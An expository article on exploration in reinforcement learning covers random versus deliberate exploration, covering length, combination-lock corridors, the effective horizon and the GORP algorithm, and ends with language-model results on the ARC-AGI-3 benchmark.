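### When the agent should never stop

Both kinds of agent explore less and less on an ordinary panel. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes an environment where this would be a mistake. Each day, a student who doesn't know the digits of π may guess any number of them. The teacher pays the student if every digit is right and charges a fee if any is wrong, and both amounts grow with the length of the guess.

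In the formal version, the agent guesses the start of a hidden infinite sequence of positive whole numbers. With one choice of the parameters, a correct guess of the first k numbers earns a reward of 2ᵏ and a wrong one brings a penalty of 2ᵏ⁻¹. Each guess at the next number has a one in four chance of being right, however many guesses have already failed.

Suppose the agent knows the first k numbers and can earn 2ᵏ at every step by repeating them. Finding the next number takes four guesses on average. The three wrong guesses lose 2ᵏ each and the right one earns 2ᵏ⁺¹, for a total loss of 2ᵏ. Repeating the known numbers for those four steps would have earned 4 × 2ᵏ, so the search leaves the agent 5 × 2ᵏ behind. Every later step then earns 2ᵏ⁺¹ instead of 2ᵏ, so the agent catches up after five more steps. This is true for any k, because all the amounts are proportional to 2ᵏ.

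An agent that stops searching could therefore always have done better by finding one more number first. An agent that only searches also does badly, because it loses one income for each number it finds and the incomes keep doubling. Arumugam and colleagues prove that neither kind of policy is optimal. Total rewards can be infinite here, so they compare policies by their expected total rewards up to step T as T grows, and they note that an optimal policy need not exist.

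They conclude that an agent whose policy depends only on what it knows must keep choosing at random between searching and earning. Earning doesn't change what the agent knows, so without randomness, an agent that once chose to earn would do so forever. An agent that also counted its steps could switch between the two on a schedule. The agent also needs some patience. With these numbers, a discovery is worth the search only if γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 5, so an agent with a discount factor below 5/6 shouldn't search at all.

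Bounded rewards allow a discounting agent to stop exploring. If no action can pay more than 1 coin, an agent that earns 0.9 per step and has γ = 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 coins from further discoveries. As it grows more confident that little is left to find, the expected gain falls below the cost of looking. In the guessing game, however, the possible gain grows as fast as the cost. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that a language model searching for better answers to a prompt may be in a similar position, if there is no limit to how useful an answer can be. When people score answers on a fixed scale, the reward is bounded, however many answers are possible.

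With bounded rewards, an agent that discounts the future eventually stops trying new buttons, even if the supply is unlimited. If each button has a uniform prior and γ is 0.99, an untried button always has an index of 0.870, so the agent stops trying new ones once it finds a button whose index stays above 0.870.

A finite action set matters more for an agent that wants low regret. On a panel with ten buttons, the agent can try each one often enough to identify the best with any confidence it likes, but it can never finish searching a panel with endless buttons. The best of n buttons has an average payout rate of 1 − 1/(n + 1), so an agent that stops after 99 buttons falls on average at least 0.01 coins per step short of what is possible, and its regret grows linearly. To bring its average loss to zero, it has to keep trying new buttons for as long as it runs, though less and less often.

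## Random action in an environment with states

An agent with ten buttons and no display can press any button at any step, and pressing at random takes about 29 presses on average to try them all. If there is a display and each button's effect depends on the number shown, the agent can only try button 4 at number 17 once it has reached 17. Random action then becomes a random walk through the numbers, and the environment determines how often the walk visits each one. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that an agent that explores a bandit by occasional random actions can still keep its regret over T rounds to order T^(2/3), but in an environment with states, the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

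### Covering length and Q-learning

The covering length L of an exploring policy is the number of steps it needs to have at least a one-half probability of trying every action in every state, wherever it starts. For random pressing on the ten-button panel without a display, L is 27. The agent can make the chance of missing something as small as it likes by exploring for longer. Each stretch of L steps succeeds with probability at least one half, so after ten stretches the chance that some action is still untried in some state is at most 1 in 1,024.

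*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) measures the covering length in episodes instead of steps for tasks whose episodes always begin in the same state. If μ is the probability that an episode includes the action that is hardest to reach, the covering length is at least 1/(2μ) episodes.

Covering length matters because it limits how long a simple learner needs. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is its estimate of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose it takes a in s, gets a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates the estimate:

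Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b))

The maximum is over all actions b in the new state, γ is the discount factor, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The agent learns without a model of where actions lead. But each step updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so the agent learns nothing about actions it never tries.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, turned covering length into a learning time. Suppose the nth update for an action in a given state uses α = 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1. With high probability, every estimate is then within ε of the true value after a number of steps of order

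(L^(1+3ω) · V² / ((1 − γ)²ε²))^(1/ω) + (L/(1 − γ))^(1/(1−ω))

up to logarithmic factors, where V is the largest possible total discounted reward. From then on, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate falls short of the best policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

Both terms are powers of L, so a moderate covering length guarantees a moderate learning time. The bound grows most slowly with L when ω is about 0.77. It then grows roughly as L^4.3, so doubling the covering length multiplies it by about 20.

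With ω = 1, the agent would give equal weight to everything it has seen, and Even-Dar and Mansour prove that the learning time can then grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). One example is an environment with a single state and one action that always gives a reward of 0, where γ = 0.9 and the initial estimate is 1. With ω = 1, the estimate takes about five billion updates to fall to 0.1, because each update relies on an estimate that is still too high. With ω = 0.77, it takes about 2,700.

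Theorists still use this approach. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) bounds a covering time in its analysis of a form of Q-learning that maximises average reward.

### Two corridors of twenty moves

Suppose a panel has two buttons and a display that starts at 0. At each number, one button is right, but the agent doesn't know which, and it may be a different one at each number. The right button adds 1 to the display, or does nothing at 20. In the first version of the panel, the wrong button subtracts 1, or does nothing at 0. In the second, the wrong button sends the display back to 0. An agent that knew the right buttons would need 20 presses to reach 20 in either version.

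For the first corridor, let hᵢ be the average number of random presses needed to get from i to i + 1. At 0, half of all presses work, so h₀ = 2. At any other number, the agent makes one press, and half the time it lands on i − 1 and has to get back to i before it can try again:

hᵢ = 1 + ½(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)

This simplifies to hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + 2, so the 20 moves take 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 40 = 420 presses on average. A corridor of n moves takes n(n + 1) presses on average.

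For the second corridor, let eᵢ be the average number of presses needed to reach i from 0. To reach i + 1, the agent first has to reach i and then press once more. Half the time that press is wrong, and the agent has to start again:

eᵢ₊₁ = eᵢ + 1 + ½eᵢ₊₁

So eᵢ₊₁ = 2eᵢ + 2, which gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and in general 2^(n+1) − 2. For 20 moves, the average is 2,097,150 presses. This is also the average number of fair coin tosses needed to get 20 heads in a row.

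| Moves | Wrong button costs one step | Wrong button returns to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,097,150 |
| 40 | 1,640 | about 2.2 trillion |

The covering lengths differ just as much. In the first corridor, L is at most 2,772, because a walk from one end to the other and back tries nearly everything on the way. In the second, L is about 3.9 million.

The first corridor is easy only because right and wrong presses are equally likely. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a corridor where one action leads a step forward and the other three lead a step back. A random walk there drifts backwards, and its chance of reaching the end falls exponentially with the corridor's length. By the same method as above, a corridor of 20 steps takes about 10.5 billion presses to cross on average. If the three wrong buttons returned the agent to the start, the average would be about 1.5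 trillion.

The second corridor is a standard example, usually called a chain or a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the lock back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons, and explains why Q-learning does so badly on it. If all the estimates start at zero and the only reward is at the end, every update replaces zero with zero, so the agent learns nothing about which buttons are right until it reaches the end by chance.

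Mixing random actions with greedy ones can work worse than acting entirely at random. Suppose the agent acts at random one step in ten and otherwise presses the button it prefers, which is the wrong one at every number. It then presses the right button only 5% of the time, and 20 right presses in a row happen about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Lecture notes from the Technion work out this case for an agent whose estimates all start at zero. A tiny reward for each wrong press would have the same effect, because the agent would quickly learn to prefer the wrong button.

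Koenig and Simmons proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Q-learning no longer takes exponential time to reach a goal if every action carries a small penalty, or if the initial estimates are chosen suitably. With a penalty, the agent rates an action it has already tried below one it hasn't, so it keeps turning to new ones. Its exploration is no longer random, and it may need neither deliberate random choices nor an explicit plan.

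### When random exploration is enough

In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) looked for environments with states in which explore-then-commit works even if the agent explores at random. They count it as working if, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent follows a clearly inferior policy is at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and the required precision. By Even-Dar and Mansour's result, a polynomial covering length is enough to meet this standard.

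An earlier paper, *Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, had already related learning time to how the exploring policy spreads its time over the states and how quickly it settles into that pattern. Liu and Brunskill bound the covering length of a random walk in similar terms:

L ≤ 8K ln(4SK) · k · Σₛ 1/φ(s)

where

k = 2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1

Here φ(s) is the share of its time that the walk spends in state s in the long run, and φ_min is the smallest of these shares. In the first corridor, every number has a share of 1/21. In the second, the walk spends half its time at 0, a quarter at 1, an eighth at 2 and so on. It spends less than a millionth of its time at 20, so the agent rarely gets to try the buttons there.

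The other quantity, λ, measures how quickly the walk's position stops depending on where it started. It is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, in a version that Fan Chung defined for walks that may be more likely to go one way than the other. It is small when the walk has to pass through a bottleneck. The Cheeger constant h measures the worst bottleneck. When the states are divided into two groups, the walk spends less time in one of them, and while it is there it has some average chance of leaving on the next step. The constant h is the smallest such chance over all divisions. The eigenvalue is at least h²/2 and at most of order h, so if either is tiny, the other is too.

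In the first corridor, the worst division is near the middle, and h is 1/20. In the second, h is 1/2, because the walk returns to 0 half the time from wherever it is. The first corridor therefore has the tighter bottleneck, even though it is easy to explore. The second is hard to explore only because the walk spends so little time near the end.

A bottleneck can also slow exploration even when no state has a tiny share of the agent's time in the long run. Suppose two identical rooms are joined by a door that opens on one attempt in a million, from either side. A random walk spends half its time in each room in the long run, but the agent will usually have to try the door hundreds of thousands of times before it sees the second room.

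The proof relies on the fact that the walk reaches a given state s within k steps with probability at least φ(s)/2, wherever it starts. (Liu and Brunskill show this for a "lazy" walk that stays put half the time, since an ordinary walk may alternate between two groups of states so that its distribution never converges. The ordinary walk is at least as likely to reach s within k steps.) Each stretch of k steps therefore counts as another attempt to reach s. About K ln(4SK) visits are enough to try all K actions there with high probability, and this takes at most 8K ln(4SK)/φ(s) attempts. Adding up the steps for all states gives the bound.

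The bound is far too high to use as an estimate. For the first corridor it gives about 48 million steps, but the covering length is at most 2,772. The bound is useful for its growth rate, which is roughly the fourth power of the number of states in the first corridor and exponential in the second. The theorem assumes that the walk can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments with traps.

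### Actions that can be undone

Calculating φ and λ would be hard for most environments, so Liu and Brunskill give a condition that is easier to check. An environment has locally symmetric actions if, for any two states, the actions that can lead from the first to the second pair up with actions that lead back with the same probability.

A random walk is then as likely to step from s to s′ as from s′ to s. If it starts out equally likely to be in any state, these steps cancel and it stays equally likely to be in any of them. Every state's long-run share is therefore 1/S, as in the first corridor. The second corridor does not meet the condition, because a single press can lead from 19 to 0 but not from 0 to 19.

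The condition allows bottlenecks, since the two rooms with the door that rarely opens satisfy it. But if every action always has the same result in a given state, no door can be that hard to get through. Any group of states that the agent can leave has at least one exit, which the walk takes with probability at least 1/K from the state next to it. This makes h at least 2/(SK), so the covering length is polynomial.

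Liu and Brunskill also describe easy environments that their main theorem may not cover. In one kind, all the actions in a state have nearly the same effect, so choosing at random hardly hinders exploration. The rewards can still differ a lot, as when a robot arm can pick up a cup in several ways that take different amounts of effort. In another kind, a random step leads from any state to any other with probability at least p, so the covering length is at most 4SK ln(4SK)/p.

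### Grid worlds and video games

The clearest application is to grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to find rewards. Most grid worlds have locally symmetric actions, because a step to the left undoes a step to the right and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. In the test problem Taxi, the agent has to collect a passenger at one of four places on a five-by-five grid and deliver them to another. Liu and Brunskill also count Taxi among the easy cases, but this requires that a drop-off can undo a pick-up, which depends on the version of the game.

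In work published in 2013 and 2015, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari games. DQN explored by taking random actions. It did well at Pong but badly at Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross several rooms full of traps.

In Pong, the angle at which the ball leaves the paddle depends only on where it hits the paddle, so the player can return any ball at any angle. Liu and Brunskill simplify the game by reducing its state to the angle of the incoming ball. They ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the field, and assume that the opponent has a different fixed return angle for each angle it receives. In this simplified game, the player can get from any incoming angle to any other and back, so the actions are locally symmetric. Liu and Brunskill suggest only that this symmetry may help explain why random exploration works in the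 real game.

Montezuma's Revenge resembles the second corridor, because a player who dies has to repeat the journey from an earlier point. Pong also restarts the player after a mistake, but Liu and Brunskill argue that this does less harm there because the restarts are spread more evenly over the possible situations. They don't calculate φ or λ for either game. Foster and Rakhlin list several later methods that explore more deliberately, including Go-Explore and random network distillation.

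Covering length seems to explain only a small part of what makes real tasks hard. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated covering length for 155 environments, mostly from video games, and ran two popular algorithms, DQN and PPO, on each. Where the algorithms found the best policy, the rank correlation between the covering-length bound and the number of steps they took was 0.27 for DQN and 0.35 for PPO. The bound was typically wrong by a factor of several million. A short covering length is enough for learning but not necessary, because an agent can often act well without having seen every state.

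### When no learner can do better

The random walk takes 2,097,150 presses to cross the second corridor. An agent that remembers what each button did, and goes straight back to the furthest number it has reached after every mistake, needs only 125 on average. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives a similar example, in which a diver has to make N correct moves to reach a chest. Random action takes 2^N episodes on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50, while an agent that explores on purpose needs at most N.

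Now suppose both buttons in the second corridor raise the display by 1 with probability one half and otherwise return it to 0. An agent that acts at random takes 2,097,150 presses on average to reach 20, the same as in the original corridor, but here no other policy is faster. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) notes that in some environments the covering time is exponential in the number of states for every policy.

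The difficulty in that example comes from chance, but an environment without chance can be just as hard. Suppose the agent has to enter a password of H presses on a panel with K buttons. Each press is predictably added to the sequence on the display. After H presses, the agent gets a coin only if the whole sequence is right, and the display clears. There are K^H possible passwords, and nothing before the last press shows whether the presses so far are correct.

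Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a deterministic environment can be. They measure difficulty by the number of steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Some algorithm can do this in any deterministic environment within

H · ⌈K^H/2⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. It tries half of all possible sequences, in random order, and keeps the best. For any algorithm, however clever, there is also an environment in which it needs at least

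H · (⌈K^H/2⌉ − 1)

steps. For a code of four presses on ten buttons, these limits are 20,000 and 19,996.

The lower limit can be proved by comparing K^H panels that differ only in their password. Until an agent finds the password, it sees the same thing on every panel it hasn't ruled out, so it must act the same way on all of them. Each failed attempt rules out one password. After m failures the agent can make one more guess, so it gets the right answer on at most m + 1 of the K^H panels. For an even chance of success it has to try about half the passwords, and for a 99% chance, about 99% of them. Random choices can't improve on this, because a randomising agent chooses among deterministic methods that all have the same limit.

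The table shows the average number of presses until the first success for random pressing and for an agent that remembers its results. In the corridors, this agent tries new buttons only at the furthest number it has reached. Each environment has two buttons and requires 20 presses.

| Environment | Random pressing | Remembering and trying something new |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button costs one step | 420 | 40 |
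| Wrong button returns to the start | 2,097,150 | 125 |
| Either button returns to the start half the time | 2,097,150 | 2,097,150 |
| Password with no sign of progress | 20,971,520 | 10,485,770 |

When the agent is guessing the password, memory only keeps it from repeating failed guesses, which halves the average time. In the second corridor, memory makes the search thousands of times faster, because the display confirms each correct press and the agent can work out the 20 buttons one at a time.

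Outside help can give the agent the information it lacks. *Complexity and Cooperation in Q-Learning* (Whitehead, 1991) found that the search time of ordinary Q-learning can grow exponentially with the depth of the state space, but grows at most linearly with the number of states if the agent gets feedback from an outside critic or can watch others. On a panel with ten buttons and a password of eight presses, an agent without help faces 100 million possible passwords. If a light came on after each correct press, and a wrong press didn't erase the correct ones before it, the agent would need at most 80 presses.

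## When a short random phase is enough to act well

Random exploration takes exponentially long in the worst case, yet it often works. DQN learned to play many Atari games well by exploring at random. Covering length, the amount of random play needed to try every action in every state, doesn't explain this success. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that it might be up to about four quadrillion episodes for the first 30 steps of Pong. But DQN and PPO, a method that gradually makes successful actions more likely, both found the best policy in under 500,000 steps.

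### Judging an action by the random play that follows

The random-play value of an action is the average total reward the agent gets if it takes that action and then acts at random until the episode ends. An agent that always takes the action with the highest random-play value chooses as if it will act at random afterwards, so one might expect it to miss any reward that takes skill to reach.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on BRIDGE, a dataset they built from 67 Atari environments, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. All 155 environments are deterministic, with 3 to 18 actions and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. The episodes are short enough for a program to list every state and compute the best policy and the random-play values exactly. In about two thirds of the environments, always taking the action with the highest random-play value is optimal.

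The next table compares this property with the results of PPO.

| Highest random-play value is optimal | PPO finds the best policy within 5 million steps | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with the property and 29% of those without it. In the 15 environments without the property where PPO succeeded, an agent could find the best policy by planning a few steps ahead and using random-play values only after that.

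The property can hold even where random exploration rarely succeeds. The password panel from earlier has ten buttons and a password of four presses. After the right first press, random pressing completes the password one time in 1,000, and after a wrong one it never does. The right button therefore has the highest random-play value, 0.001 against 0 for the others. An agent that knew these values for every press would enter the password without a mistake, but discovering them takes a lot of random play.

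A tempting early reward can make the property fail. Suppose one of the wrong buttons pays 0.75 coins as a first press but rules out any further reward. Its random-play value is 0.75, far higher than that of the password's first press, even though the password earns a whole coin. Planning three presses ahead isn't enough, because a random fourth press completes the password only one time in ten, so the agent has to consider all four presses together. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that an agent may have to plan to the end of the episode.

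### Greedy Over Random Policy

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their finding into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The agent tries each of its K actions as the first action in m episodes, and acts at random for the rest of each episode.
2. It averages the total rewards and fixes the action with the highest average as its first action.
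3. In new episodes, it repeats the fixed action, then tries each of the K actions m times as its second action, again followed by random play.
4. It continues in this way until it has fixed an action for all H steps.

In effect, the agent uses explore-then-commit once for each step of the episode. Because the environment is deterministic, repeating the actions it has already committed to always brings the agent back to the same state, so its results from that state are comparable.

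The agent can also look further ahead. With a depth of d, it tries every sequence of d actions before it starts acting at random. It then picks the sequence with the highest average but fixes only the first action of that sequence. There are K^d sequences, each gets m episodes of H steps, and the agent repeats all this for each of the H actions it has to fix. The total number of steps is therefore

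H² · K^d · m

GORP is a tool for analysis and is much simpler than DQN, but it found the best policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE environments.

### The effective horizon

Greater depth and more episodes per sequence both make GORP slower, and the effective horizon combines them in one number:

H_eff = min over d of (d + log_K m_d)

Here m_d is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy at depth d. With the best choice of depth, GORP needs H² · K^(H_eff) steps, so each additional unit of effective horizon multiplies the learning time by K. The worst-case bound for deterministic environments has the full episode length H as its exponent, so GORP is much faster than that bound if H_eff is much smaller than H.

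On the password panel, GORP with a depth of 1 has to try each button often enough to complete the password by chance. It needs about 694 episodes per button for a 50% chance of getting all four presses right, so the effective horizon is 1 + log₁₀ 694, or about 3.8, only slightly less than the full episode's four presses. GORP takes about 111,000 presses in total.

If the panel pays a coin for every correct press until the first mistake, GORP needs only one episode per button, because the right button always brings at least one coin and the others bring none. The effective horizon is 1, and the agent learns the password in 4² × 10 = 160 presses. The effective horizon would still be 1 if the password were 50 presses long, or if the panel held back the coins until the end of the episode. With delayed coins, the agent can still tell from the totals which button was right, but an agent that ignored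 everything after its next press would see no difference between the buttons.

Most environments are too complicated for an exact calculation like this. If a depth of 1 is enough and rewards are never negative, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H_eff ≤ 1 + log_K(Q · V/Δ²) + log_K(6 ln(2HK))

where Q is an action's random-play value, V is the most the agent can still earn from the current state, and Δ is the difference between the best random-play value there and the next best. The bound uses the largest value of Q · V/Δ² along any optimal course of play. If only one sequence pays, Q and Δ are both 1/K^(H−1) and V is 1, so the first two terms add up to H. If every correct press pays, Q is at most 2, V is at most H and Δ is at least 1, so the same terms add up to at most 1 + log_K(2H).

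In the Atari game Freeway, the player uses three actions to guide a chicken across a busy road. For the first 50 steps, the formula gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2. GORP should therefore need no more than about 180 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. A more careful calculation lowers the effective horizon to 8.1 and the number of steps to about 18 million. DQN and PPO each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

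There is a simpler bound for environments where the only reward is for reaching a goal. Suppose that after any action that keeps the goal within reach, random play gets there with probability at least p. A single success shows that the action was a good one. After ln(2H)/p episodes, the chance of having seen no success is at most 1/(2H), so over all H steps the chance of a mistake is at most one half. This gives

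H_eff ≤ 1 + log_K(ln(2H)/p)

In a small empty MiniGrid room with three actions and 100 steps, p is about 1/729, so the effective horizon is at most 8.5. A tighter calculation lowers the bound to about 1.6.

The effective horizon also helps explain why random exploration worked in Pong but not in Montezuma's Revenge. In the shortest version of each game in BRIDGE, the action with the highest random-play value is always optimal. But the effective horizon is at most 3.2 for Pong (20 steps, six actions) and at most 8.2 for Montezuma's Revenge (15 steps, 18 actions). The corresponding upper bounds on GORP's learning time are about 120,000 steps for Pong and four trillion for Montezuma's Revenge.

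### How well it predicts real learning times

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other ways of bounding learning time. One is the planning window, the number of steps an agent must plan ahead if it ignores all later rewards. Another multiplies the numbers of states, actions and steps, which gives a bound for an agent that explores on purpose. The table shows each bound's rank correlation with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed in the environments where they found the best policy. It also shows the median factor by which each bound was wrong.

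| Bound | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median error, PPO | Median error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The effective horizon ranks the environments by difficulty about as well as one algorithm's results predict the other's (the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.77). In 86% of cases, it also correctly predicts whether an algorithm will succeed within five million steps. But an error factor of 31 is too large for someone to rely on the bound when budgeting a training run.

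The effective horizon usually can't be calculated in advance, because that requires a complete table of the environment's states, actions and rewards. For some BRIDGE environments, this table took days to build. Anyone who had it could work out the best policy directly, without exploring. The effective horizon is therefore more useful for explaining why learning succeeded or failed than for deciding how long an agent should explore.

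It also doesn't account for generalization. To find the best policy for the first 30 steps of Pong, GORP needs more than 80 million steps of training, over 160 times as many as DQN or PPO. GORP has to learn what to do separately at each step of the episode. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks in DQN and PPO learn how to hit the ball once and reuse the skill whenever the ball comes back.

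Full-length games are too large for an exact calculation, so Laidlaw and colleagues instead ran GORP on seven Atari games with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. It outperformed both DQN and PPO in two games and one of them in three more. This suggests that random-play values can be informative over long episodes too, though it doesn't test the bound.

### Mixing greedy and random actions

GORP explores and then commits as separate phases of each step, while DQN does both at once. With ε-greedy exploration, DQN follows its current estimates except for occasional random actions, so most of its experience is close to its current policy. It can quickly discover an improvement that requires changing one or two actions, but may take an extremely long time to find one that requires changing many.

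*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* measures this with the myopic exploration gap:

α = max (V′ − V)/√c

Here V is the average total reward of the agent's current greedy policy, and V′ is that of another policy. c measures how rarely exploration produces evidence about the two policies. At every step, the exploring agent must be at least 1/c times as likely as either policy to reach each state and take each action there. The maximum is over all alternative policies, so a small improvement that is easy to find can count for more than a large one that is hard to find.

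Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows at most in proportion to 1/α², ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. The agent may need about c episodes to get one relevant observation, and the number of observations it needs grows with the inverse square of the difference in reward, as in a bandit. Dann and colleagues also construct environments where the number of episodes spent on poor policies must grow as 1/α².

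The main example is a grid world where each episode lasts 13 moves, just enough for the agent to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Suppose there are four possible moves and the agent acts at random one time in ten. At each step, it then has a 1 in 40 chance of making any particular move that its current policy doesn't favour. If the only reward is at the goal and the current policy is wrong at every step, the agent makes all 13 correct moves about once in 7 × 10²⁰ episodes.

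Now suppose there is a breadcrumb with a small reward every three moves along the way. The agent needs at most three unusual moves to reach the next breadcrumb, and these come up together once in 64,000 tries on average. The agent can then add that part of the route to its policy and start looking for the next breadcrumb. But if the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal, the agent learns to follow them and gets stuck almost as badly as it would with no breadcrumbs.

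The regret bound depends on the number of actions, h, that the agent must change to find an improvement. Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem, regret over T episodes is roughly at most of order T^((h+1)/(h+2)). For h = 1 this is T^(2/3), the same rate as explore-then-commit in a bandit. For h = 13 it is T^(14/15), which is barely slower than linear.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that the myopic exploration gap is often so small that the bound is useless. In their counterexample, going left at every step earns one coin per step, or H coins in total, while going right at every step earns H − 1 in total. The effective horizon is 1, because the first coin already shows that left is better. But the analysis must also cover an agent that has settled on going right. That agent would have to change every action to do better, so the bound is again of order K^H.

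The objection seems right, and an ε-greedy agent should do much better here than the bound suggests. It will sometimes go left by chance, and from there it can use the coins to improve its play step by step, even while it still prefers to start by going right. The myopic exploration gap doesn't count this progress until the whole left route is better than the right one. But with the misleading breadcrumbs, nothing on the way to the goal indicates progress, so the pessimistic bound is appropriate.

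The two approaches also differ on reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. Dann and colleagues show that the standard form of shaping doesn't change the myopic exploration gap in an environment with finitely many states. They attribute its practical benefits to the agent's initial estimates being too high or too low. Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments and used the effective horizon to predict the change in learning time. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. With the planning window, the correlations were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN, so neither measure predicts the change well for both algorithms.

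### Environments with an element of chance

GORP relies on returning to exactly the same state, which an agent usually can't do if its actions have random effects. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the method to such cases in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They modified the BRIDGE environments so that at each step the agent's previous action has a 25% chance of repeating, whatever the agent chooses. In more than half of the modified environments, an agent can still get at least 95% of the best possible return by always taking the action with the highest random-play value.

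The SQIRL algorithm also learns what to do one step at a time. For each step, the agent plays many episodes, using what it has learned for the earlier steps and then acting at random. It then trains a neural network to predict the later reward from the state and the action taken. The network lets the agent use results from similar states, so it doesn't need to see any state twice. To look further ahead, the agent retrains the network on the network's own predictions, once for each extra step.

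If a depth of d is enough and total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the stochastic effective horizon for that depth is

d + log_K(1/Δ²)

where Δ is now the smallest difference that the agent has to detect between the best action and the next best. With ten actions, a depth of 1 and a difference of 0.1, this is 1 + log₁₀ 100 = 3. The number of steps SQIRL needs is exponential in this quantity and not in the length of the episode, provided the network predicts well in situations like those it was trained on.

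Each algorithm had five million steps to learn each of the 155 modified environments. PPO found the best policy in 96, DQN in 76, SQIRL in 69 and GORP in 26. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed. Its learning times had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

This is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed largely in environments where random play is informative. However, the comparison overstates how well SQIRL would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned its depth and number of episodes separately for each environment. They present it as a way to understand the other algorithms, not as a replacement.

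### Learners that bring knowledge with them

An agent that has learned something useful elsewhere can start exploring with a policy that already favours promising actions, instead of choosing uniformly at random. The definition of the effective horizon still applies, with this policy in place of random play.

Suppose an agent on the four-press password panel starts with a bias toward the right button and presses it half the time at every step. After the right first press, it completes the password one time in eight instead of one in 1,000. GORP then needs only seven episodes per button instead of 694, and the effective horizon falls from 3.8 to about 1.8. The agent still has to explore, but it needs 1,120 presses in total instead of 111,000.

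Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea by starting PPO from a pre-trained policy in 82 BRIDGE environments. For Atari games, they trained the policy to imitate recordings of human players. For Procgen, they trained it for 25 million steps on 500 other levels of the same game. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much starting from this policy changed PPO's learning time. Predictions from covering length were far off, and the planning window can't predict any change because it doesn't depend on the exploring policy.

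Prior knowledge can also slow an agent down. If it led the agent to press the right button on the password panel only one time in 100, the agent would do worse than one with no prior knowledge. If the agent never pressed the right button, exploring with that policy would never reveal the password. Laidlaw and colleagues guarded against this by rewarding the policies during pre-training for keeping some variety in their actions.

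### Language models in games without instructions

Language models bring much broader knowledge to an unfamiliar environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well AI systems explore when they don't know the rules. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and gives no instructions or goal. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and the option to select a cell, which makes at most 4,102 actions if each cell is counted separately. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols to limit how much a player's general knowledge could help.

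A short random phase isn't enough to win these games. Before accepting a game, the Foundation had a program play it at random for a million steps to check that it could not beat any level after the first. Players also lose points for unnecessary actions. According to *Schema* (2026), the score for a level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the player's, squared, up to a maximum of 1.15. The baseline comes from people playing for the first time. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of a point. Later levels count for more, and reasoning between actions does not lower the score.

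In March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its growing record of the game. NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by placing it in a fuller agent system. Memory had a similar effect in the corridor where every mistake sends the agent back to the start.

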